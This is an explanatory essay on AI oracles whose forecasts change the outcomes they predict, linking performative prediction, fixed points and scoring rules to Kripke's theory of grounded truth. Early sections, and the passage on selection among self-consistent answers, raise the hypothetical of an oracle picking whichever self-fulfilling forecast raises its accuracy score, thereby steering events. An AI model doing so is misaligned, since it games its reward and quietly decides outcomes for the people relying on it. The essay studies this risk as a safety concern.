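# When an AI Predictor's Answer Changes the Outcome: Groundedness, Fixed Points and the Design of Questions

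## How a prediction can change what it predicts

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. People act on those answers, and their actions can change the outcome the oracle predicted. If a newspaper prints an oracle's forecast that a bank will probably suffer a run, depositors who read it may start the run by withdrawing their money. The forecast is then one of the causes of the event it describes. Depending on the question, there may be exactly one answer that is still correct after people have reacted to it, several such answers, or none.

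The proposal to build AI as an oracle predates current models. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed it in 2012, and Bostrom returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes an oracle as a system that forecasts events without autonomously pursuing goals. Such a system could be useful and also safer than an agent, which might gather resources or resist correction to reach its goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are working on a version that they call Scientist AI. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026), the hope behind all these designs is that a system that only reports its beliefs cannot develop the drive to reshape the world that makes agents dangerous.

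People question an oracle because they mean to act on its answers. Heitzig regards this influence as the oracle's purpose rather than a defect. Nobody would have a reason to consult an oracle whose answers changed nothing. Cutting the system off from the internet doesn't remove the influence, because it works through the people who read the answers. If developers reward the oracle for accuracy, and several different answers would each come true once given, the oracle could in principle choose among them to raise its score.

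Recent results have made this a practical concern, because readers have better reason to act on a forecast that is usually right, so AI forecasts are likely to gain influence as they improve. An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found that ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than the ten best AI systems, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals had led by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. AI forecasts are also cheap, whereas a team of expert humans cost thousands of dollars and took weeks, as Alexander recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

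### Morgenstern, Merton and Popper

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 book that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because people would react to any widely believed forecast in ways that made it false. He compared the forecaster's position to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, Moriarty will go to Dover, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out too, and the reasoning never ends. Ludwig von Mises gives a simpler example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people are told in May that the boom will last until a crash in December, they will try to sell before December, which ends the boom early.

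A false prediction can also make itself true. The sociologist Robert Merton named this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), where he told a parable about the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency reached its depositors. They queued to withdraw their money, the queue alarmed others, and within two days the bank was insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "in the beginning, a false definition of the situation", which prompts behaviour that makes it true. He mentioned the reverse, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Karl Popper's later term, the "Oedipus effect", covers influence in both directions and comes from the myth in which a prophecy leads a king to abandon his son, who then kills him without recognising him.

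Merton thought that predictions could change what they predict only in human affairs. He pointed out that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

### The reaction map

Suppose the oracle announces a probability p for some event. The reaction map f takes p to f(p), the probability of the event once the oracle has announced p. For the comet, f is constant because the number astronomers publish does not affect the chance of its return. For a bank, f is generally not constant, because announcing a high probability of failure can frighten depositors into withdrawing their money.

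Machine-learning researchers call the second situation performative prediction, a term from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field that grew out of it, using mostly everyday examples. If everyone leaving a concert takes the route that a navigation app names as the fastest, it stops being the fastest. Some American school districts forecast which pupils will graduate and spend extra money on those with poor prospects, hoping they will graduate despite the forecast.

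Suppose a pupil at the school has a 0.6 chance of graduating without tutoring and a 0.8 chance with it, and the school pays for tutoring whenever the forecast is below 0.7. Then f(p), the pupil's chance of graduating once the forecast p is announced, is 0.8 when p is below 0.7 and 0.6 otherwise. If the forecast is 0.6, the school pays for tutoring and the true chance rises to 0.8, but if the forecast is 0.8, the school does nothing and the true chance stays at 0.6.

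A fixed point, or self-consistent answer, is an announcement p for which f(p) = p, meaning that it is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. The comet's map has exactly one fixed point, which is the comet's actual chance of returning. The school's map has none, so no forecaster can tell this school the pupil's chances and be right.

The baseline is the probability of the event if the oracle gives no answer. For the pupil it is 0.6, because the school pays for tutoring only if the forecast is low. An oracle that reports this baseline triggers the tutoring and is wrong by 0.2, even though the baseline might seem the honest answer. For Merton's bank, the baseline probability of failure was close to zero because, by Merton's account, the bank would have survived for many years without the rumour.

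We need one more piece of notation to separate what an announcement causes from what it reveals. Suppose half the banks in a region are sound and half are weak, with hidden losses. An oracle with access to their books announces a 0.9 probability of a run only for the weak ones. Printing 0.9 sets off a run with probability 0.95 at a weak bank and 0.5 at a sound one. A reader who sees 0.9 in the paper should expect a run with probability 0.95, because the number is a sign that the bank is weak. If a prankster instead prints 0.9 about a bank chosen at random, a run follows with probability 0.725, the average of 0.95 and 0.5.

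The expression do(p), from Judea Pearl's work on causation, stands for the prankster's case. It treats the announcement as set from outside, so the announcement has effects but is not evidence about its own causes. In the reaction map, f(p) is the probability of the event given do(p). Heitzig treats the announcement the same way for an oracle that models its own report as the product of upstream causes such as its training. Otherwise, an oracle considering whether to announce 0.9 could mistake its own tendency to do so for evidence about the bank.

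"Self-fulfilling" is a looser term than "fixed point". Oesterheld and colleagues apply it to every fixed point, which would make a correct forecast of the comet self-fulfilling. Merton's definition excludes that forecast because it requires the belief to start out false. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, also requires that at least some of the people involved fail to see how their own belief brought about the outcome. Here, an announcement is self-fulfilling if it helps to make itself true and self-defeating if it helps to make itself false.

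### A forecast of a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues turn Merton's parable into a formula. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw. The probability of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The formula is an illustration and is not based on data from a real bank. When p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and f(p) = p. At any other value the product is not zero, so these are the only fixed points.

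| Printed forecast, p | Chance of a run once printed, f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.946 |

The formula applies only when the newspaper prints a number. The baseline, which is the chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing, is a separate fact about the bank and can't be determined from the table. It is not f(0), because f(0) is the chance of a run after the newspaper prints that a run is impossible, and depositors may react to that announcement.

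Suppose an editor who knows f wants to print a number that will still be accurate after readers respond to it, and starts with a draft of 0.5. Printing 0.5 would make the probability of a run 0.476, so the editor changes the draft to 0.476. Printing that would make the probability 0.446, so the editor changes the draft again. The tenth correction brings it to about 0.116, and further corrections bring it arbitrarily close to 0.1. If the first draft is 0.7, the corrections raise it to 0.718, then 0.738, and reach 0.880 after ten, approaching 0.9. The same arithmetic applies to a newspaper that publishes each number in turn, provided readers respond to each as if it were the first.

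The slope of f at a fixed point determines whether nearby drafts move towards it or away from it. If a draft misses the fixed point by a small amount, the next draft misses it by roughly that amount times the slope. Differentiating the formula at 0.1 gives 1 − 1.5(0.1 − 0.6)(0.1 − 0.9) = 0.4, so an error of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.004 in one step. At 0.9 the slope is 0.64, so errors shrink more slowly. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so an error of 0.01 grows to about 0.012, then 0.015, and the drafts move away towards 0.1 or 0.9, depending on which side of 0.6 they started. In general, repeated correction settles at a fixed point if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and moves away from it if the slope is above 1 or below −1.

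So 0.6 is correct if the newspaper prints exactly that number, but a forecaster searching by trial and error would never reach it. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the definition of "performatively stable" used in the machine-learning literature, which is that a model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. With the scoring method described below, all three fixed points pass that test, including 0.6, so a performatively stable answer is not necessarily one that repeated correction would reach.

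Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader can draw no useful conclusion from a forecast if the true probability may be far from the printed one. This worry is minor in the bank-run example, where the printed probability p differs from the true probability f(p) by at most 8.1 percentage points, at p = 0. But the choice of p can move the chance of a run from about 8% to nearly 95%, so even if an oracle were close to accurate every time, its answer could still determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

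### Rewarding honest forecasts

The standard way to grade forecasts, whether to train a forecaster or to pay one, is with a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule awards points based on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability of an event is q maximizes their expected score by reporting q, and strictly proper if q is the only report that does so. This definition assumes that the report does not affect q.

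The quadratic score is a common example. In its simplest form, a forecast of p earns 1 − (1 − p)² points if the event happens and 1 − p² if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3, and honestly reports 0.3, earns 0.51 points if it rains and 0.91 if it stays dry, for an expected score of 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79. Reporting 0.1 instead gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.19 + 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.75. Reporting 0.5 also gives 0.75, and reporting 0 gives 0.70.

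Some sensible-looking rules lack this property and reward exaggeration. Suppose the forecaster reports a probability p of rain and earns p points if it rains and 1 − p if it stays dry. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.3, reporting 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.58, while reporting 0 gives 0.70.

A little algebra shows why the quadratic score works. The expected score for reporting p when the true probability is q comes to

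1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The middle term measures how uncertain the event is. It is largest when q is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. Since a forecast does not change the weather, the forecaster cannot change that term, and the only way to gain points is to minimise (p − q)² by setting p equal to q. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Its negative is the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models on text.

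In the bank example, q = f(p), so the forecaster's report changes the middle term as well as the last one. The argument for honesty therefore no longer holds.

### Existence, uniqueness and selection

The examples so far raise three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a self-consistent answer exists. The school has none, because its reaction map jumps from 0.8 to 0.6 without meeting the line f(p) = p. A map without jumps always meets that line somewhere, by a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer that economists used in 1954 to answer Morgenstern.

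A question that has a self-consistent answer may have more than one. The comet example has one, and the bank example has three. When there is only one, an oracle that reports only self-consistent answers doesn't have to choose between several, but reporting that answer may still bring about an outcome its users would rather avoid.

When several predictions would each prove accurate if published, something other than accuracy has to determine which one the oracle gives. An oracle that prints 0.1 about the bank is exactly right, and so is one that prints 0.9. No later check against the frequency of runs could fault either. In the editor's case, the accident of the first draft determined the answer, since anything below 0.6 led to 0.1 and anything above it led to 0.9. With an AI system, it might be the scoring rule, the training procedure, a rule that people set beforehand, or a preference that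 the system acquired without anyone intending it. Heitzig locates the danger of oracles in this selection rather than in their influence, because a system that picks one self-consistent answer over another is choosing what will happen to the bank.

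## Grounded and ungrounded sentences, and what they show about an oracle's answers

Philosophers of language have studied existence, uniqueness and selection in sentences about their own truth. The liar is the sentence "This sentence is false". If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true, so neither value is consistent. The truth-teller is the sentence "This sentence is true". Either value is consistent, and nothing outside the sentence favours one over the other. "Snow is white" has neither problem, because its truth depends only on snow.

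The philosopher Saul Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, gave the first rigorous definition of a grounded sentence, though the informal idea is older. To find out whether "Most of what the witness said is true" is true, we check what the witness said. If the witness said that someone else was lying, we check that person's statements too. A sentence is grounded if this search ends in sentences that do not mention truth. For the liar and the truth-teller, the search leads straight back to the same sentence. Ford (2026), in *Inhabiting Kripke's truth via a working paracomplete formal arithmetic*, compares ungrounded sentences to computer programs that never finish running.

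Kripke was writing about language, not forecasting, so applying these ideas to an oracle is an analogy. The analogy works well for sorting questions but less well for deciding how an oracle should handle the troublesome ones.

### Assigning truth values in stages

In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that a formal theory with arithmetic and ordinary two-valued logic cannot contain a word "true" that works in the usual way for all of the theory's own sentences, because a liar sentence then produces a contradiction. His remedy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) explains, was a hierarchy of languages, each with a word for truth that applies only to sentences lower down, so that nobody can state the liar. Kripke objected that English has one word "true" rather than a series of them, and that speakers often cannot know which level of the hierarchy their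 use of the word would need.

Kripke's alternative is modelled on teaching the word "true" to someone who has never met it. The teacher tells the learner to call a sentence true exactly when they would assert it, and false exactly when they would deny it. A learner who would assert "Snow is white" can now also assert "'Snow is white' is true". They can then assess sentences about that sentence, and so on.

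In the formal version, "true" starts out undefined for every sentence. At each stage, we use the current meaning of "true" to work out which sentences are true and which are false. At the next stage, "true" applies to the true sentences, does not apply to the false ones, and stays undefined for the rest.

This needs rules for sentences with undefined parts. Kripke mainly uses the strong three-valued tables of the logician Stephen Kleene. The table for "P or Q" is:

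| | Q true | Q false | Q undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| P true | true | true | true |
| P false | true | false | undefined |
| P undefined | true | undefined | undefined |

The negation of an undefined sentence is undefined. "P and Q" is true if both parts are true, false if at least one is false, and undefined otherwise. One can read "undefined" as "not yet settled". If P is true, then "P or Q" is true even if Q is not yet settled. "Some" works like a long "or", and "all" like a long "and".

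Here is what the procedure does with five sentences.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | All later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Snow is white" | true | true | true | true |
| B: "A is true" | undefined | true | true | true |
| C: "B is true or D is true" | undefined | undefined | true | true |
| D: "D is false" (the liar) | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| E: "E is true" (the truth-teller) | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

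A does not contain the word "true", so it gets a value at once. B gets its value one stage after A, and C one stage after B. C is true even though it mentions the liar, because an "or" sentence needs only one true part. D never gets a value, because it has none at stage 0 and could get one at a later stage only if it had one at the stage before. The same goes for E.

Once a sentence gets a value in this procedure, it keeps that value. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Giving "true" a definite meaning in more cases can fill gaps, but it never overturns a value that a sentence already has. Kleene's tables guarantee this because they yield true or false only when filling the remaining gaps could not change the result. The guarantee would fail if anything still undefined counted as "not true". The sentence "B is not true" would then come out true at stage 0 and false two stages later,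 once B had become true.

Since values only accumulate and the stock of sentences is fixed, the process must eventually stop adding values, though it may take infinitely many stages. For example, a list might begin with "Snow is white" and "'Snow is white' is true", and continue with one more "is true" each time. The sentence "Everything on this list is true" gets its value only at a stage after all the finite ones. Once the process stops, applying the rule again changes nothing. Kripke calls such a state a fixed point, the same term as for a forecast p with f(p) = p, and for the same reason. The fixed point in the bank example is a number, while here it is an assignment of values to the sentences of the language.

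The fixed point that the process reaches from an empty start is also the least one: every other fixed point assigns the same values and may assign more. Any fixed point includes everything in stage 0, where "true" applies to nothing. Because the rule is monotonic, applying it to both preserves this inclusion. The rule leaves the fixed point unchanged and turns stage 0 into stage 1, so the fixed point also includes everything in stage 1 and, by the same reasoning, everything in each later stage. Heitzig's oracle design relies on similar theorems, which supply least fixed points for sets of answers.

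Kripke defines a sentence as grounded if it has a truth value in the least fixed point. A, B and C are grounded, and D and E are not.

### The other fixed points

Neither the liar nor the truth-teller has a truth value in the least fixed point, but the truth-teller has one in some other fixed points. Suppose we start by stipulating that E is true, instead of leaving "true" undefined everywhere. At the next stage "E is true" comes out true, so the stipulation survives, and the process continues to a fixed point in which the truth-teller is true. Stipulating that E is false works equally well. But if we stipulate that the liar is true, "D is false" comes out false at the next stage, and if we stipulate that the liar is false, it comes out true. The liar has no truth value in any fixed point. Kripke uses the word "paradoxical" only for sentences like this, so the truth-teller is ungrounded but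 not paradoxical.

Some ungrounded sentences can consistently take only one value. Kripke's example is "Either this sentence or its negation is true". If it were false, its negation would be true, so one of the two alternatives would hold and the sentence would be true, which is a contradiction. Taking it to be true leads to no contradiction. But the stage-by-stage process never assigns it a value, because working out its value would require already having it.

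Kripke calls a fixed point intrinsic if it never conflicts with another fixed point about a sentence's value. An intrinsic fixed point can make this sentence true. It cannot give the truth-teller a value, because some other fixed point gives the truth-teller the opposite one. There is a largest intrinsic fixed point, which assigns as many values as possible without making an arbitrary choice. This is a useful precedent for an oracle because it separates the question of whether the facts settle an answer in advance from the question of whether only one answer would be consistent.

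### Two other ways of handling the gaps

Under Kleene's tables, the sentence "The liar is true or the liar is not true" is undefined because both of its parts are. Many people find this odd, since the sentence has the form "P or not P". Kripke also considers supervaluation, a method due to Bas van Fraassen that avoids this oddity. It counts a sentence as true if two-valued logic makes it true under every way of filling the gaps, and as false if it is false under every way. This makes "P or not P" true immediately. Supervaluation is also monotone, so it has its own least fixed point and its own class of grounded sentences. Schindler (2014) points out in *Axioms for Grounded Truth* that "liar or not liar" belongs to that class even though neither half does. Kripke did not recommend one method over the other.

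Schindler also sets out Hannes Leitgeb's definition, which makes groundedness prior to truth instead of deriving it from truth. A sentence depends on a set of other sentences if, once we have decided which sentences in the set are true, no decision about sentences outside it can change whether the original sentence is true. A sentence is grounded if it depends, directly or through a chain of other sentences, only on facts that have nothing to do with truth.

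The revision theory has no truth-value gaps. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta devised it independently, and Gupta and Nuel Belnap gave the standard account in a 1993 book. It starts with a guess that assigns true or false to every sentence. Evaluating each sentence under that guess gives a new set of values, which becomes the next guess. If the first guess is that the liar is true, the next is that it is false, and the value keeps alternating forever. The truth-teller keeps whatever value it started with.

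The revision theory settles some cases that Kleene's tables leave open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* gives an example with three sentences:

- X: "Y is true or Z is true."
- Y: "X is true."
- Z: "X is not true."

Whatever the first guess about X, either Y or Z comes out true at the next step, so X comes out true at the step after that. From the third revision on, X and Y are true and Z is false, regardless of the starting point. Most three-valued methods leave all three sentences undefined. The entry also counts the ways to assign true or false to every sentence so that "'P' is true" holds exactly when P does. There is exactly one way if these three are the only sentences in the language that could cause trouble, two if the truth-teller is the only one, and none if the liar is.

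The newspaper editor followed this procedure when correcting drafts of the bank-run forecast. Each draft was a guess, and f turned it into the next one. The first draft determined where the corrections ended up, as the first guess does for the truth-teller. The forecast of the pupil's graduation behaves like the liar, because corrections to it alternate between 0.6 and 0.8 forever.

### Nixon and Dean

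Kripke took his best-known example from the Watergate scandal, which had forced Richard Nixon from office. In the example, John Dean, formerly Nixon's White House counsel, asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each man means his claim to cover the other's assertion. This is impossible in Tarski's hierarchy, because each assertion would have to be at a higher level than the other.

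Ordinarily, we can judge both assertions without difficulty. Suppose Dean has made at least one other statement about Watergate and it was true. Then Nixon's assertion is false, and we can establish this without considering Dean's assertion about Nixon. Dean's assertion is true if everything else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, and false if any of it was true, so both assertions are grounded.

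If the two assertions stay the same but all the other statements by both men about Watergate were false, each assertion is true exactly when the other is false. We can take Dean's as true and Nixon's as false, or the reverse, and as with the truth-teller, nothing else in the record decides between the two options.

A similar exchange can produce a liar paradox. Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Suppose that Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, and that Jones has said nothing else on the subject. Nixon's remark about Jones then determines whether most of Nixon's assertions are true. If Jones is right, Nixon's remark is true, so most of Nixon's assertions are true and Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, Nixon's remark is false, so most of Nixon's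 assertions are false and Jones is right.

You cannot tell this from the grammar or meaning of Jones's sentence. Kripke concludes that there can be "no syntactic or semantic 'sieve'" that removes the bad sentences and keeps the good ones. Whether a sentence is grounded usually depends on facts, including facts the speaker does not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives an example from Charles Parsons, in which someone writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without realising that they are in room 101.

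Experts miss such cases too. According to a story that Kripke repeats, Bertrand Russell once asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and took Moore's "no" to be the only falsehood Moore had ever uttered. But if everything else Moore said was true, the "no" was paradoxical rather than false. If it were true, Moore would never have said anything false, so it would be false. If it were false, Moore would have said something false, so it would be true. An oracle with an otherwise perfect record would produce the same paradox if it answered "no" to Russell's question.

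### Yes/no questions to an oracle

Suppose an oracle must answer yes or no to the question "Will the bank suffer a run on Friday?", and that the answer together with the facts about the bank fully determines what happens. There are then only four ways in which the outcome can respond:

- A run happens whichever answer the oracle gives.
- No run happens whichever answer it gives.
- A run follows "yes" and no run follows "no", because depositors believe what they read and act on it.
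- A run follows "no" and no run follows "yes", because the central bank lends the bank enough money to survive only if the newspaper predicts a run.

In the first two cases the question is grounded and has exactly one true answer. When the outcome copies the answer, either answer would be true once given, just as we can stipulate either truth value for the truth-teller. When the outcome reverses the answer, neither answer would be true once given, as with the liar.

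For oracles, a grounded question is one with a constant reaction map. This definition is closer to supervaluation and to Leitgeb's definition than to Kleene's tables. Suppose a bank's depositors stay calm if the newspaper prints the oracle's answer as "no", while a "yes" frightens them but also prompts an emergency loan large enough to prevent a run. There is no run either way. We can write "there is no run" as "the oracle answers no and depositors stay calm, or the oracle answers yes and the loan arrives". Before the oracle has answered, each half is undefined under Kleene's tables, and so is the whole. Under supervaluation, the sentence is already true, because it holds for both possible answers. The oracle can safely answer "no" here. To do so, it needs to know what would follow each answer, but it doesn't need to know its own answer first.

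Kripke's point about sieves applies here too, because the same question can be grounded in some circumstances and ungrounded in others. If a newspaper prints the answer to the question about the bank on Thursday, the question may well be ungrounded. It is grounded if a researcher instead locks the answer in a drawer until Saturday, or if the government has guaranteed every deposit and depositors trust the guarantee, so that no headline can frighten them. A filter based only on wording will therefore make mistakes in both directions. Rejecting every question about banks would exclude the one whose answer is in the drawer, and accepting every question about astronomy, on the strength of Merton's remark about Halley's comet, would let in some that are ungrounded. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid, Dimorphos, by crashing a spacecraft into it, so a forecast that an asteroid will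 hit the Earth might now prompt a mission that makes the forecast false.

Checking questions one at a time is not enough either. In the encyclopedia's article on the liar, Max says that Agnes's claim is true, and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. Neither refers to their own claim, but together the two claims form a liar. Two oracles can get into the same position. Suppose a newspaper prints two answers in the same edition. One oracle answers whether the central bank will step in, and another answers whether there will be a run. The central bank steps in exactly when it reads that there will be a run. Depositors run exactly when they have not read that the central bank will step in. With the other oracle's answer held fixed, neither oracle can affect the event it was asked about, so each question looks grounded on its own. Yet no pair of answers is true:

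| Printed: central bank steps in? | Printed: run? | Central bank steps in? | Run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | yes |

In every row at least one printed answer is wrong. Whoever certifies the questions has to consider the whole set of published answers together.

### From yes and no to probabilities

A yes/no oracle can announce only 0 or 1. An outcome that depends on its answer must either copy the answer, so that both answers are self-consistent, or reverse it, so that neither is. Letting the oracle announce any probability from 0 to 1 adds a case to the four above, in which the outcome depends on the answer but exactly one answer is self-consistent. Suppose the chance of a run on some bank is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p when the oracle prints p. Printing 0 gives a 0.2 chance of a run and printing 1 gives a 0.7 chance,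 but only 0.4 is correct once printed.

This gives four kinds of question.

| Reaction map | Example | Self-consistent answers | Comparable sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | f(p) = 0.3 | 0.3 | "Snow is white" |
| Varies, one fixed point | f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.4 | "Either this sentence or its negation is true" |
| Varies, several fixed points | The newspaper's bank-run forecast | 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 | The truth-teller |
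| Varies, no fixed point | The pupil's chances of graduating | None | The liar |

Only the question in the first row is grounded. The question in the second row has only one correct answer, so, like an intrinsic fixed point, it leaves no room for an arbitrary choice. But giving that answer still changes the outcome. If the chance of a run was 0.1 with nothing printed, printing the correct forecast raises it to 0.4.

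Some questions that reverse a yes-or-no answer also have a correct answer if the oracle can give probabilities. Suppose f(p) = 1 − p, so that the higher the probability of a run the newspaper prints, the more help the bank receives and the less likely the run becomes. An answer of 0 or 1 makes itself false, as in the liar sentence. But f has a fixed point at 0.5, so an oracle that may print 0.5 can be right. Correcting drafts would not find that answer, because a draft of 0.3 leads to 0.7 and then back to 0.3. The school's question has no fixed point even with probabilities, because its reaction map has a jump.

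Groundedness in Kripke's sense is all or nothing, but a reaction map can depend on the forecast more or less strongly. If the strongest possible forecast moves the chance of a run from 0.300 to 0.301, the question is strictly ungrounded, but the difference does not matter in practice. One would therefore want to know how far f departs from a constant.

### Where the analogy fails

Kripke responds to the liar by denying it a truth value, but "There will be a run on Friday" will be true or false by Saturday, whatever the oracle answers. Suppose the central bank rescues the bank if the newspaper prints the oracle's "yes" and leaves it to fail if the newspaper prints "no". Then "yes" prevents the run and "no" allows it, so neither answer would be true if the oracle gave it. The oracle's version of the liar is therefore not a paradox about truth, and we don't need three-valued logic to describe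 Friday's events. At most, that logic describes what the oracle can settle beforehand without taking its own answer into account.

Time also matters for the truth-teller, "This sentence is true." Calling it true is an arbitrary choice that changes nothing else in the world. An oracle faces a similar choice when asked whether a bank will close, if the outcome will match whatever it answers. But its answer comes before the outcome and helps cause it. If it says "yes," people withdraw their money and the bank closes. Kripke could leave open which fixed point best fits natural language, perhaps because the choice in his case was harmless.

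The stage-by-stage construction has no clear counterpart in the bank's case. It works because "undefined" is a neutral starting point from which values can only accumulate, but depositors need not behave monotonically. They might leave their money where it is while the newspaper prints nothing, withdraw it on reading a forecast of 0.3, and put it back on reading 0.5 because they expect a rescue. So there is no reason to expect that starting from silence and adding information step by step will lead to a stable answer. The useful parts of the analogy are the classification of questions and the lesson about wording, which do not depend on the construction.

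### Declining to answer

An oracle could decline to answer questions that have several self-consistent answers or none, much as Kripke leaves ungrounded sentences undefined in the least fixed point. It would then say nothing false, but declining would still affect the outcome. If it declines to forecast the pupil's chances, the school pays for no tutoring, and the pupil is less likely to graduate than if the oracle had wrongly forecast 0.6.

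Readers can also learn something from a refusal. Suppose a newspaper prints a forecast for every bank in a region except those where the forecast might itself cause a run. A sound bank has enough cash to withstand a bad headline, so the banks missing from the list are mostly weak ones. Depositors who know the policy will notice the gap and may start to withdraw their money. The baseline therefore depends on how readers interpret the missing answer. A newspaper that never prints forecasts about any bank reveals nothing about a particular one, but it gives up forecasts about sound banks that it could have printed safely.

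Logicians have met a related difficulty, which they call revenge, where the classification meant to resolve a paradox brings it back. Suppose we classify the sentence "This sentence is not true" as neither true nor false. Whatever is neither true nor false is not true, and that is what the sentence states, so it seems to be true. Kripke's language avoids this problem only because its speakers cannot express the classification. They can leave the sentence without a truth value, but to say that it is not true, they have to use another language. Kripke admits that this brings back something of Tarski's approach, writing that "The ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us."

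The corresponding question for an oracle is "Will you either answer 'no' to this question or decline to answer it?" If the oracle answers "yes", it has done neither, so the answer is false. If it answers "no", it has done one of them, so that answer is false too. If it declines, it says nothing false, but the correct answer is then "yes", which anyone except the oracle can truthfully give. The same thing happens when the oracle is asked whether a bank will fail and a newspaper prints its answer. The bank gets a rescue if the newspaper prints "yes" and fails if it prints "no" or nothing. After the oracle declines and the run takes place, a bystander can truthfully answer "yes", although that answer would have been false if the newspaper had printed it. Unlike the theorist who classifies the liar, the oracle has not contradicted itself, but declining did not help the bank.

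A similar case arises in the Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever. The solver has to identify three gods, one who always tells the truth, one who always lies and one who answers at random, by asking yes/no questions. In 2008 Brian Rabern and Landon Rabern used the fact that a truthful god cannot answer some questions, such as "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", and treated the failure to answer as information. In *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate*, Wintein (2011) asks when such reasoning is legitimate and proves a theorem that gives conditions under which a language can contain liar and truth-teller sentences and also a word "ungrounded" that applies to exactly the right sentences. The main condition is that no sentence uses that word to refer back to itself, as "This sentence is ungrounded" does.

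By analogy, an oracle could reliably print "this question is ungrounded" instead of an answer, so long as printing the label does not affect whether it is correct. But it might if people read the label. Suppose the newspaper prints that the bank's survival depends on the newspaper's forecast. The central bank reads this and guarantees every deposit. After that, no forecast can start a run, so the question is no longer ungrounded. To decide whether to print the label, the oracle has to predict how people will react to it, just as it would for a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9.

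## When an answer exists that stays true once announced

Morgenstern thought that correcting a public forecast for people's reactions was futile, because they would react to the correction too. In 1954 two papers showed that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon election forecasts.

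In the commodity model described in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), the price depends on what suppliers expect it to be, and their expectations depend on the public forecast. Suppose that if wheat farmers expect a price of P dollars a bushel, they plant an amount that makes the price 20 − 1.5P dollars, or zero if that is negative. If nobody publishes a forecast, they expect last year's price of $6, so the actual price will be $11. An economist who works this out and keeps quiet will be right. If the economist publishes $11 and the farmers believe it, they plant so much that the price falls to $3.50. Publishing $3.50 would instead raise the price to $14.75, and further corrections would end up alternating between $0 and $20. But if the economist publishes $8 and the farmers believe it, the price will be $8.

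In the wheat example, the forecaster solves for the correct forecast, $8, in advance and publishes it once. Repeatedly correcting a published forecast in response to the public's reaction would never settle on an answer. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to be about such corrections gradually catching up with the public's reaction, which Grunberg and Modigliani called a tempting mistake in their reply, *Reflexive Prediction* (1965).

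Simon's paper dealt with two ways polls might move votes. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, defines a bandwagon effect as a shift in votes towards the leading party and an underdog effect as a shift towards a trailing one. Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If each point of forecast support above 50% lowers the candidate's result by 0.4 points, publishing 54% reduces the result to 52.4%, and the forecast that stays correct once published is about 52.9%. If each point instead raises the result by 0.4 points, the correct forecast is about 56.7%.

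Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting society is the ordinary one of making a correct private forecast. Their conclusion depends on conditions that are easiest to see in a picture.

### Crossing the diagonal

We can plot f in a square, with the announced probability p along the bottom and the resulting probability f(p) up the side, and draw the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any point where the graph of f meets the diagonal is a fixed point. Since f(0) cannot be less than 0, the graph starts on or above the diagonal. Since f(1) cannot be more than 1, it ends on or below the diagonal. If f is continuous, its graph has no breaks, so it must meet the diagonal at least once.

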